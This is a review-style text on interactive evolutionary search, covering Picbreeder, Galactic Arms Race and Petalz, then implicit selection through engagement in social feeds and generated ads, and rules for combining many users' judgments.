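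The bound also depends on how the person answers. Picbreeder users could select from 1 to 14 of the 15 pictures, which allows 32,766 combinations and raises the bound to almost 15 bits per round. Scoring every picture out of 100 would raise it to about 100 bits, but much of that would be noise because, as Takagi observes, people can't really tell a 62 from a 63.

Showing more pictures per round adds little information. Going from 15 to 30 doubles the number a person has to inspect but adds only one bit per pick. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the total information, so it matters a lot how soon people tire. This is also why Picbreeder's designers introduced branching, which lets one user continue from another's published picture.

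### Early remedies for fatigue

The simplest remedies make each round less tedious. Sims's program estimated how long each formula would take to draw and discarded the slow ones before the user saw them. Takagi and others replaced scales of 100 or 200 points with five or seven levels. In user tests, this significantly reduced fatigue. Coarser scores give the search less information, but in simulations this made a significant difference only after several tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most people would have stopped.

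Sounds are harder to judge than pictures because users hear them one at a time and must compare them from memory. In a speech-processing task, marking the best sound so far and letting users replay it whenever they liked was significantly more effective than a conventional display.

Another approach is to show fewer and better candidates. One system estimated scores for 200 candidates from their distance to those the user had already rated, then displayed only the best ten. However, distance predicts a user's preferences only roughly. Takagi points out that the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression a face makes far more than the hair and nose do, and that users judge candidates relative to the rest of their generation, so old ratings go out of date. Gains in simulation are also weak evidence that a remedy will help real users. Using predicted scores to arrange candidates on the screen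 worked well in simulation, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. Similarly, a technique for speeding up the search did well on seven mathematical test functions but did not significantly reduce fatigue in people evolving drawings of faces.

People got better results when they could do more than choose. In a system for reconstructing a suspect's face, users could freeze a feature they thought was right, so that mutation and crossover didn't change it. Each round took 30 percent longer, but users finished sooner overall, and the faces were significantly closer to the target. Freezing a feature shows which part of the picture the person likes, which a pick alone can't show.

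Takagi also describes a system that plotted the candidates on a two-dimensional map, where the user could point to a promising area for the program to try. With a population of 20, it matched an ordinary search with a population of 100 to 1,000. The test used mathematical functions with known scores, so it showed that people can help guide a search, but not that the map makes matters of taste less tiring to judge.

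The most drastic way to reduce the demand on a person's attention is to consult them less often. One group evolved rules for identifying eight kinds of damage in stainless steel and consulted a person only once every 100 generations. The scores changed sharply at the 100th or 200th generation, which suggests that the person's choices made a difference. At that rate, 20 choices would cover 2,000 generations. Between choices, the program must select on its own, which it could do here by checking its rules against known examples of damage. Someone breeding pictures out of curiosity has no such examples to provide, and Woolley and Stanley later proposed using novelty search for selection in such cases.

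## Shared image breeding: Picbreeder and Endless Forms

Picbreeder addressed fatigue by letting people continue one another's work. The website opened in August 2007, and its *About* page credits the idea to Jimmy Secretan, then a graduate student at the University of Central Florida. His research group had been discussing programs that used NEAT to breed pictures. These programs could produce recognizable faces and spaceships, but someone who bred a good spaceship couldn't pass its genes to a friend to develop further.

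### How branching works

A Picbreeder user could begin with random pictures or with any published picture. The user then kept choosing parents until a picture seemed worth publishing. To branch from a published picture, the user opened a copy of its network, and the program bred the first grid from that copy. The original stayed on the site, so other people could breed different pictures from it.

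A user who branches from an existing image inherits structure that an earlier user spent time finding. In an example from Secretan and colleagues, one person needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from scratch. Branching from that image produced a different landscape in 14 generations, because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already there.

Branching also means that people don't have to agree. The Living Image Project, an earlier website that pooled visitors' votes to choose parents, completed only 25 generations in 14 months. On Picbreeder, two people who wanted to change the same face in different ways could each take a copy. Every published branch added a picture to the collection without removing any.

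Users still had to find a picture worth branching from. The front page displayed the highest-rated pictures, the most branched ones, promising new ones and eight chosen at random. The random selection gave unpopular pictures a chance to become stepping stones.

### What the users produced

Secretan and colleagues report that by August 2010 Picbreeder held over 7,500 published pictures, which had taken over 155,000 selections to breed. The researchers had made 827 of the pictures themselves. About 88 percent of the collection branched from an earlier picture.

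The average session lasted 20 generations, and half lasted no more than 11, so individual users tired about as soon as Takagi's rule of thumb would suggest. But the average picture had 151 generations behind it, spread over about 10 earlier sessions. Because pictures shared ancestors, users made only about 21 selections for each picture they published, and each selection contributed to the ancestry of roughly seven pictures. Branching also raised the limit on how much information people's choices can convey. A lineage of 151 single picks can convey up to about 590 bits, compared with 78 bits for 20 picks.

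Secretan's team focused on Picbreeder's 763 top-rated pictures, which had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Only about 15 of them (1.97 percent) had evolved in 20 generations or fewer. The team concluded that people working alone would probably not have found the rest.

However, the other top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations of ancestry, barely more than the site-wide average of 151. Long ancestries therefore distinguished Picbreeder from single-user programs, but not its best pictures from its ordinary ones. One person may also go well beyond 20 generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a later archive of 9,758 Picbreeder images and found that 29 percent of sessions passed 20 generations, with the longest reaching 765.

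Ratings only partly predicted which pictures would have top-rated children. The 763 top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general. That comes to only about 280 children, so more than 60 percent of the top-rated pictures either came from a parent outside the top-rated group or started from scratch. Secretan and colleagues took this as a reason to keep every picture.

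They also took the higher figure for top-rated parents as a reason to promote popular pictures. However, popular pictures may have had more top-rated children only because greater exposure led more users to branch from them. About four times as many users branched from a top-rated picture as from an average one (1.09 against 0.27), which matches the roughly fourfold difference in top-rated children.

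### A few enthusiasts and many spectators

The site received over 85,000 visits in its first three years, but just over 500 people registered, and most visitors only looked. The designers added a button that let people start breeding without signing up, and anonymous users eventually contributed 15.5 percent of the pictures.

Even among registered users, the work was unevenly spread. The ten who published the most, about 2 percent of the total, made over half of the top-rated pictures. One person published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection. Active users influenced a mean of 2.3 others through branching, but the median was zero. Branching allowed many people to share the work, but in practice Picbreeder relied heavily on a few who enjoyed it.

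Growth then slowed. Seven years after the launch, Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reported almost 10,000 pictures and more than 1,000 users, so about three-quarters of the pictures came from the first three years. The original site went offline around 2016, but a version of it has since returned.

Pictures bred over more generations were rated hardly any higher. The correlation between a picture's cumulative generations and its average rating was 0.088, so generations accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. The networks did grow over the generations, with cumulative generations having a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of nodes and 0.97 with the number of connections. But network size was also only weakly correlated with ratings, at 0.12 for nodes and 0.11 for connections.

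Picbreeder's ratings don't show that longer breeding made pictures more appealing. Secretan and colleagues compare this to people still admiring the *Mona Lisa* after centuries of later art. Noise may also have weakened any correlation between breeding time and ratings, because the average picture received only 1.37 ratings and its score depended heavily on who happened to rate it. Secretan's team conceded that the method could not match expert artists.

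### The car that came from an alien face

The best-known Picbreeder discovery is a car that Stanley bred by accident. He had branched from another user's picture of an alien face, hoping to get more alien faces, but over the following generations the eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels. Someone looking for a car would not have started with the alien face, because it didn't look like a car. The discovery also depended on the other user's different taste, since Stanley would not have bred the alien himself.

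Other lineages changed in similar ways. An image called the Skull descended from shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Earle and colleagues traced a car in the archive back through a frog and an eye to a face. Picbreeder's breeding tips encourage users to expect such changes. They suggest that binoculars could become a face, with the two circles as eyes, and that a letter C could become a telephone.

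These stories show that useful ancestors can look nothing like their descendants, so a person who rejected everything unlike a car would have missed this route to one. Stanley draws a stronger moral than the stories support: "You can only find things by not looking for them." Other routes may exist. The stories are also all successes picked out in hindsight, and nobody counted how many aliens led nowhere.

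### Turning discoveries into targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this lesson by using an automated search to try to recreate six pictures that people had already bred on Picbreeder. The search used the same software and the same kinds of mutation, but a formula replaced the person, rewarding each candidate for resembling the target picture.

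The formula compared the brightness of every pixel in a 128-by-128 image, along with the differences in brightness between neighboring pixels. For a candidate value c and a target value t, the mismatch was

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

A value that was off by 0.1 therefore had a mismatch of 0.39, and one off by 0.5 had a mismatch of 0.92. A picture's fitness was 1 minus the square of its average mismatch, and a run succeeded if fitness rose above 0.75.

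Woolley and Stanley let the automated search examine far more pictures than people had needed. Users had reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures. Each automated run had 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations, for a maximum of 4.5 million pictures. They ran the search 20 times for each target.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
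|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The search often recovered the two easiest pictures, though with needlessly large networks. It found the Eye once and never found the other three. Woolley and Stanley concluded that making the pictures into objectives had kept the search from finding them.

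The algorithm had already produced all six pictures when people were choosing, so it was not to blame. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate formula for measuring resemblance would have made things worse. The ancestors of the Eye looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, so a search using a perfect formula would have rejected them even more firmly. They also checked that the formula they used could guide a search. When they supplied the correct network structure for the Simple picture and left only the weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

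A harder objection to answer is that the two searches had different tasks. The users could stop at anything they liked, while the automated search had to find one particular picture, a much less likely outcome. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. They respond that a search should get credit for consistently producing interesting things, whether or not it can repeat a particular one. This is a sensible standard for open-ended search, but it leaves the cause of the failures uncertain. To show that the objective was to blame, they would have needed to compare the automated search with one that had no objective and see which came closer to the six pictures.

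Later work with other methods also limits the conclusion, because it shows that a fixed target is an obstacle for only some kinds of search. Earle and colleagues report that adding quality-diversity search helps to reach known Picbreeder images, and that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works well on a suitable network. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error.

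The settings of the automated search may have influenced the size of the oversized networks as much as the objective did. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley display, the best networks had around 20 functions and 25 connections, whatever the target. That is far more than the Simple picture needs, but less than half the connections in the original Skull.

### The same picture from two different networks

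In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to copy three Picbreeder images (the Skull, a butterfly and an apple), then compared the copies with the originals in both the images produced and the networks' internal representations.

Gradient descent failed in all three attempts to reproduce the Skull using the irregular wiring that had evolved on Picbreeder. Kumar's team therefore rebuilt the evolved network as a conventional one, with nodes arranged in layers and each node connected to every node in the next layer. Extra nodes passed values along unchanged, so the rebuilt network still produced exactly the same picture. The team then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the Skull. The two networks produced practically identical images.

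CPPNs are useful for this kind of study because every node can be drawn as a picture, by coloring each point according to the node's output there. In the evolved Skull, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted through to the output. The whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns, some of which corresponded to recognizable parts, such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained copy, the node pictures formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

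Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved Skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained copies usually smeared the picture or broke its symmetry.

They call the better arrangement a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network represents each regularity, such as symmetry, once and reuses it, and factored because features that ought to vary independently have separate controls. In a fractured entangled representation, the network represents the same regularity separately in different places, and changing one feature disturbs others.

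People on Picbreeder could produce well-organized networks without looking inside them. If a network was so fragile that most mutations ruined it, the user had little to choose from in the next grid and was likely to move on. A network whose mutations kept producing good variations was more likely to have descendants. Livestock breeders also changed hidden traits, often for the worse, but on Picbreeder the hidden changes seem to have helped.

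Kumar and colleagues also stress the order of discoveries. Symmetry entered the Skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, well before any image looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing in the process favored establishing the symmetry first.

### How much of this is due to people?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained networks looked disorganized only because meaningful features were spread across several nodes, which pictures of single nodes wouldn't reveal. They recombined the nodes mathematically to bring out the main patterns, but the trained Skull looked only slightly more organized. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and the evolved Skull still varied sensibly while the trained one still broke down. Networks with a more ordinary type of node gave similar results.

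The larger uncertainty is about the cause, because the evolved and trained networks differed in several ways at once. Besides being chosen by people rather than shaped by a formula, the evolved networks started small and grew, while the trained ones had all their connections from the start. Kumar's team acknowledge that NEAT probably contributed. They think the absence of an objective may matter more and cite the oversized networks in the 2011 experiment, but those networks were similar in size across all six targets, which makes them weak support. The three images also came from a selection of Picbreeder's notable successes, so they may not represent the thousands of others.

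Earle and colleagues came close to separating these influences by rerunning Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the images instead of people. When they changed the weights of the network behind one skull bred this way, the picture changed fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But no weight had as clear an effect as opening the mouth. Because the rerun kept NEAT but removed human choice, this suggests that growing a network gradually accounts for some of the good organization. Human choice might account for the cleaner controls in the original skull, but the new skull was also cruder, and one example isn't enough to tell.

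The structure of the network may also matter. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions if the number of layers and the density of connections fall within a narrow range. If so, gradient descent does not inevitably produce the disorder found in the trained copies, and avoiding that disorder may not require people.

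The consequences of this difference are easier to show. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as a gap between observing a system and intervening in it, since two networks can agree on every output and still respond differently when someone changes them. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested one such change by studying catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new.

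Their simplest case is the function y = |x|, a V shape with identical sides. A hand-built network can compute it as y = k|x|, with one weight setting the slope k of both sides. If this network is retrained on the right side alone, first to make that side slightly steeper and then to restore it, the left side should follow both changes and end where it began. A network that learned the sides separately might recover the right side but damage the left, which was no longer in its training data. Lehman and Stanley repeated this cycle many times and measured the error on the side they had not retrained. They ran a similar test with Picbreeder networks, and in both settings the well-organized networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch.

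This advantage held only when the new material was a variation that the well-organized network could already make easily, and too large a change in slope could break even a hand-built network. Lehman and Stanley also found that copying the internal organization of a good network into a fresh one reduced forgetting. The benefit therefore seems to come from the organization itself, which a network can have without its own history of human selection.

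Most of this evidence comes from a handful of pictures. The forgetting experiments use the Skull again, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) again uses the butterfly to illustrate a good representation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar internal flaws, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 could do both, but its correct answers don't show whether the underlying organization had improved.

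### Breeding objects and photographs

Endless Forms, a website by Jeff Clune and Hod Lipson, applied Picbreeder's approach to three-dimensional objects. The CPPN takes three coordinates instead of two, and its output indicates whether there is material at that location. Running it at points throughout a block of space produces a solid shape, which a 3D printer can make.

Judging an object is harder than judging a picture, because a person sees only one side at a time and can't tell by looking whether a chair will hold someone's weight. Secretan and colleagues had hoped that furniture and car companies would let customers breed designs this way. They cautioned that such a business would need to attract many users, which Picbreeder had struggled to do.

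Ganbreeder, which appeared in November 2018, kept the breeding and sharing but replaced the encoding with BigGAN, an image generator already trained on a large collection of photographs. In *Ganbreeder.app*, Simon describes it as an experiment in exploring complex spaces of images and says its name comes from Picbreeder. Users could produce variations on an image, mix it with another, and share the result through a link.

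Each Picbreeder picture had its own network, but every Ganbreeder picture came from the same trained generator, and breeding changed only its input numbers. Users could therefore start with fur, leaves and buildings, which might take hundreds of generations to evolve from a blank network, if they appeared at all. But the photographs used to train the generator also strongly influenced what users could find, which Simon understates by calling the generator "simply the engine". Kumar and colleagues note that generators of this kind often have meaningful directions of variation, such as one that changes a single feature of the image, but that they also inherit the biases of their training data.

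On all these sites, people had to stop and choose. *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking* (2013) proposes using people's gaze instead. Televisions, computers and phones could infer preferences from where people look, so someone could help design an object without deliberately selecting anything.

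## Selection through use in evolving games and generated media

With implicit selection, the program breeds from whatever people use most, so nobody has to stop and choose, or even know that a search is going on.

### Weapons that breed when players fire them

*Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game* (Hastings, Guha and Stanley, 2009) describes a free online game that selects weapons through use. Players fly spaceships, fight aliens, pirates and one another, and collect weapons that the game evolves as they play. The game infers which weapons players like from what they fire, because asking them would have interrupted the fun.

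Each weapon shoots a stream of particles controlled by a CPPN, the kind of network that generates Picbreeder's pictures. In every frame, the network takes a particle's position and distance from the ship and sets its speed, direction and color. All weapons fire the same number of particles with the same strength, so only the pattern evolves. The pattern still matters in a fight, because a wide, slow spray blocks incoming shots, while a narrow, fast one hits distant targets.

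A ship carries three weapons. Firing one raises its fitness at a constant rate and lowers the fitness of the other two at the same rate, within limits of 1 and 1,000. Suppose the three start at 400, 300 and 200, and each shot changes each weapon's fitness by one point. After 200 shots with the first weapon, the values are 600, 100 and 1.

When a player destroys an enemy base or a boss, the game creates a new weapon in one of three ways:

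- 80 percent of the time, it picks a parent from the weapons that players are carrying, with odds proportional to fitness, and mutates the parent's network.
- 10 percent of the time, it takes a weapon from the spawning pool, a collection that the developers evolved before release.
- 10 percent of the time, it makes a random network.

For someone playing alone with the three weapons above, those 200 shots raise the first weapon's chance of being picked as the parent from 44 to 86 percent.

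The spawning pool also gets evolution started. Players begin with simple weapons that shoot straight ahead and cannot breed. If the game picks one of these as a parent, it substitutes a weapon from the pool.

Each new weapon appears in space with a miniature preview of its firing pattern. It can produce offspring only after a player takes it, which means giving up one of the three weapons on board. Players therefore select twice, first by choosing which weapons to carry and then by choosing which to fire. In multiplayer mode, the parents come from everyone's ships, but each new weapon has only one parent, so the game doesn't average players' tastes and several styles can spread at once.

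### Results of the public release

Galactic Arms Race opened to the public on June 2, 2009. By July 30, its official server had 1,007 player accounts and had produced 379,081 weapons. Players had picked up 132,722 of them, or 35 percent, and fired 23.7 million shots. Picbreeder took three years to collect about 155,000 selections, while Galactic Arms Race recorded nearly as many pick-ups in two months of ordinary play.

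Some of the weapons surprised the developers, including one that built a wall of particles in front of the ship and another that laid a protective line along each side. Weapons had evolved for 16 generations on average, and the longest lineage reached 98. Styles became popular for a time and then gave way to others.

Experienced players mostly abandoned the starter weapons, which made up only 4 percent of the weapons held by players above level 50, even though the game paid players to trade in an evolved weapon for a starter. Hastings and colleagues infer that players preferred the evolved weapons. But the starters only shoot straight ahead, so they are easy to improve on, and the spawning pool contained good weapons from the start. Comparing these players with others who received only random weapons would help show how much the players' choices contributed. The team suggested a comparison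 of this kind for future work, though to learn how much players value novelty.

The shot counts also can't show why players liked a weapon. When players fought one another, they more often favored weapons whose particles stopped at a fixed distance and hung there as a hazard, which suggests that they cared about winning. Hastings and colleagues leave open how much looks mattered compared with tactical value. They regard this as a strength of the method, because players' behavior will reflect whichever one they care about and the game will produce more of it. This argument is good if the aim is to keep players happy, but less helpful if the aim is to find interesting things, because a dull but effective weapon and a fascinating one can have the same shot count.

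A related weakness of the fitness rule is that, on any one ship, a weapon that needs constant firing gains fitness quickly and lowers the fitness of the other two. The designers had meant the loss of fitness for unused weapons to stop weapons that need a lot of firing from taking over.

Other games have used similar scoring. Pantaleev's *In Search of Patterns* describes a small text-based role-playing game that evolves new character abilities and scores them by how players use them.

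### Flowers with a price

*Petalz* (Risi, Lehman and colleagues, 2015), a Facebook game in which players bred flowers and displayed them on a virtual balcony, added a market. Players bred flowers deliberately, as on Picbreeder. They chose one flower to mutate or two to cross, received up to five seedlings, and decided which to plant. The implicit signals came from which flowers they then displayed, put up for sale, or bought from others.

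Sellers could ask between 10 and 9,999 coins, which players earned in the game. They paid 10 percent of the asking price to list a flower for up to six days, which discouraged them from flooding the market with poor ones. At any price, the fee was worth paying only if the seller thought the flower had at least a one-in-ten chance of selling. A listing therefore reflected the seller's guess about other people's tastes, and a purchase showed that someone would give up coins for the flower, whereas players of Galactic Arms Race make no such sacrifice when they fire a weapon.

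In a four-month trial, 22 testers, including the five authors, bred 3,703 flowers. They made 826 listings and 241 purchases. Players could also "like" a flower, but only 130 flowers received any likes, so the market and the balconies provided information about many flowers that nobody had rated. The signals broadly agreed:

| Flowers | Average number of likes |
|---|---|
| All flowers bred | 0.04 |
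| Listed for sale | 0.36 |
| Displayed on balconies | 0.50 |
| Sold | 0.64 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because listing a flower also showed it to more people who could like it. Flowers sold for an average of 164 coins, while the average asking price was 217, so some buyers may also have chosen a flower more for its low price than because they liked it.

The market helped people build on one another's work. About 73 percent of the flowers on balconies descended from flowers that other players had bred, and the average balcony flower had seven contributors.

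Petalz eventually had over 1,900 registered users and 38,646 unique flowers, or about 20 per user. Risi and colleagues added a chart of 80 flower species for players to complete, because many people enjoy having a goal. This gave players a new reason to breed or buy flowers they didn't find attractive. Players could also pay real money for a 3D-printed flower, which would have been a stronger sign of interest. But the service had printed only 24 by the time of the paper, mostly for the researchers and their colleagues.

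### How exposure passes for preference

People can only use what they come across. Suppose a website offers ten flowers that visitors like equally. Half the visitors take whichever flower is at the top, and the other half pick at random from all ten. The top flower then gets 55 percent of all uses, with 50 percent coming from the first group and 5 percent from the second.

The site then breeds ten new flowers in proportion to use and gives the top spot to a descendant of the most-used flower. If s is the leading family's share of the flowers on offer, its average share in the next round is

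s′ = 0.5 + 0.5s.

The family's share grows from 10 percent to 55, 78, 89 and then 94 percent over four rounds. The other nine families almost disappear, although visitors liked them no less. The usage records would look the same if visitors had strongly preferred the winner.

The leading family would level off at about two-thirds if a fifth of the new flowers came from elsewhere, as a fifth of the weapons do in Galactic Arms Race. Putting a random flower in the top spot would do more, because it would reveal that visitors had no preference. Real feedback can be stronger than in this example, since people also copy popular choices. Habit has a similar effect, because a player who has learned to aim one weapon may keep firing it when a more interesting one is available.

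On social media, exposure is hard to separate from preference. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter's ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88 percent. But they counted the likes weeks after the tweets appeared, so the lack of likes may have been a cause of the reduced visibility for some tweets and a result of it for others.

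### What people use and what they endorse

Even when things get equal exposure, people may use ones they wouldn't choose on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage.

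In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

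Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). These also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

So engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what people wanted, but a poor one for politics. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has its own drawbacks, although participants had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had chosen about half of them.

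The gap between use and endorsement also depends on which kind of use the program counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

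Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to posts they object to, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. They haven't tested this directly, and their data on individual behavior covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

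Platforms can supplement engagement data with surveys, but people answer them far less often than they click. MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports that Facebook users can now describe in writing what they want to see. Like a survey, this asks people for deliberate judgment, but one instruction can apply to many posts.

### When use changes what gets made

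Twitter's algorithm selected from posts that people had already written. Clicks changed who saw a post, and affected what people wrote only indirectly, as they learned which posts the algorithm promoted. In Galactic Arms Race, by contrast, what the game made next depended directly on what players used.

Many AI-driven feeds still only rank existing content. Mehrotra (2026), in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*, reports that Instagram got better at predicting what users would watch next, and that users spent more time scrolling as a result. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses to generate recommendations for live streams made by people. Steering the system toward likely clicks raised the click rate by 0.39 percent and watch time by 0.69 percent.

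A feed of generated videos doesn't necessarily involve implicit selection either, because watching counts as selection only if it changes what the generator makes next. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes one such feed. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced an app for creating AI videos, but the company withdrew the app in April 2026. Google has applied for a patent on shows that would star the viewer and draw on their profile, though Yildirim cautions in *Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You* (2026) that the company may never build them.

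The best-documented cases of use shaping what a model generates come from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write ads that people click. They started with past ads that advertisers had run in several wordings, with the same picture and audience settings. They used pairs of these wordings to train a second model to predict which would get the higher click rate. They then trained the first model to write text that the second scored highly, with a penalty for length because the ads otherwise tended to become too long.

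The test ran for ten weeks in 2024 and included 34,849 American advertisers. It partly resembled interactive evolution, since advertisers saw the model's suggestions and decided which, if any, to use. Those with the new model got a 6.7 percent higher click rate than those with a model trained to imitate selected ads. Click rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of views, so showing an ad more often doesn't automatically raise it. It is still only a proxy for what advertisers want, which is usually sales, but sales were too rare to give a reliable signal.

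*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that generates whole video ads to match viewers' predicted interests. One model predicts the content and style a viewer would like, and others write instructions and produce the video. Because this is slow, the system makes videos in the background and stores them. If it has nothing suitable, it shows the closest match and queues the missing video. Clicks, likes and purchases help train the models that make later videos.

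The full system increased advertising revenue by 1.87 percent over a strong system that picked from existing videos. About half of this gain came from a better way of describing videos, which raised revenue by 0.90 percent even when the system picked from existing ones, according to Cheng and colleagues' own results, though they credit the gain to generation. Revenue also doesn't measure whether viewers were glad to have seen the ads.

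Both advertising systems optimize for a fixed measure of success, so neither is an open-ended search. They also rely on predicted use, not just actual use. Facebook's ad-writing system learned from a model of past clicks, and Kuaishou added predicted engagement to its training signal because real responses were too few and arrived too late.

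## Combining many people's judgments

A search with more than one user needs a rule for combining what they want. Averaging their scores, the obvious rule, can favor things that nobody loves. Suppose three groups of equal size rate four styles of picture out of 10. Each group gives its own favorite style 10, the other groups' favorites 2, and a bland style 6. The bland style then has the highest average, 6, while each group's favorite averages about 4.7.

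| Style | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favorite | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.67 |
| B's favorite | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.67 |
| C's favorite | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4.67 |
| Bland | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose three equal groups each rate a different favorite style 10 and the other groups' favorites 2, while everyone rates a bland style 6. The bland style wins with an average of 6, against 4.67 for each favorite, although every group prefers something else. If the program breeds only from the winner, it loses all three favorites. Making the groups unequal lets a favorite win only if one group is a majority. When a share p of people rate a style 10 and the rest rate it 2, its average is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, which exceeds 6 only if p is more than half.

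Other rules give different results from the same scores. A program that keeps anything at least one group rates 9 or higher would keep the three favorites and drop the bland style. A program that uses the scores only to pick the best picture in each style, as quality-diversity search does, would keep all four styles.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If group A lowers all its scores to 0 except the one for its favorite, the other three styles fall to an average of 4, and A's favorite wins with 4.67. Group A gains nothing by doing this when styles don't compete with one another.

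### Merged votes and separate lines

Electric Sheep, a screensaver that the artist Scott Draves created in 1999, combines the votes of its whole audience. Users' idle computers jointly produce abstract animations, called sheep, and viewers' votes influence which sheep mate and survive (Draves, 2002, *Electric Sheep*). Draves also speculated that attention works like gravity, so that "attraction begets attraction".

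Users could steer the flock by voting and by adding sheep they had designed by hand. In *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, Draves (2005) analyzed 11 weeks of data and described the system as an amplifier of its human collaborators' creativity. Draves alone made the final selection for the artwork *Dreams in High Fidelity*, picking favorite sheep and having them rendered again in higher quality.

The Living Image Project, the picture-breeding website that pooled its visitors' votes, let each visitor cast up to 25 votes a day. Secretan and colleagues report that each new generation required 300 votes, the full daily allowance of 12 people. The project took 8,346 votes to produce 25 generations, only slightly more generations than in an average Picbreeder session. Picbreeder users made about 21 selections per published picture, so the same number of choices there would have produced roughly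 400 pictures, though a vote and a selection aren't quite the same thing. Voters also had no way to coordinate, which made it hard to breed anything recognizable.

In *Conflict Resolution and a Framework for Collaborative Interactive Evolution*, Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes (2006) asked people for their preferences only once, before the search began. Each day, up to ten participants designed a story character by choosing one of eight options for each of 12 traits, such as hat, eye color and curiosity. A program then evolved characters for 100 generations, using two scoring rules. One rule gave a character a point for every trait it shared with each participant's design. The other gave extra credit for small overlaps. Matching one of a participant's traits earned 9 points, matching two earned 8, and matching three earned 6. Four or more matches earned one point per match.

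Suppose two people want completely different characters. Under the simple rule, any mixture of their designs scores 12. Under the other rule, an even split also scores 12, but a character with 11 of one person's traits and one of the other's scores 11 + 9 = 20. Szumlanski and colleagues wanted to prevent anyone from being ignored, but here the rule gives a higher score for including just one of a person's traits than for splitting the traits evenly.

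Participants then voted on six characters. Two were evolved under each scoring rule, one combined the most requested traits, and one came from averaging the numerical codes of everyone's choices. Averaging makes little sense for a trait like a hat, because the average of hat 1 and hat 7 is hat 4, which perhaps nobody wanted. Szumlanski and colleagues report that people chose the evolved characters at least twice as often as the two unevolved ones. But four of the six candidates were evolved, so random voting would also give a ratio of about two to one. In total, the simple rule's characters received 31 votes, the other rule's 38, and the unevolved characters 32. These totals are too close to an even split to show that any method was better.

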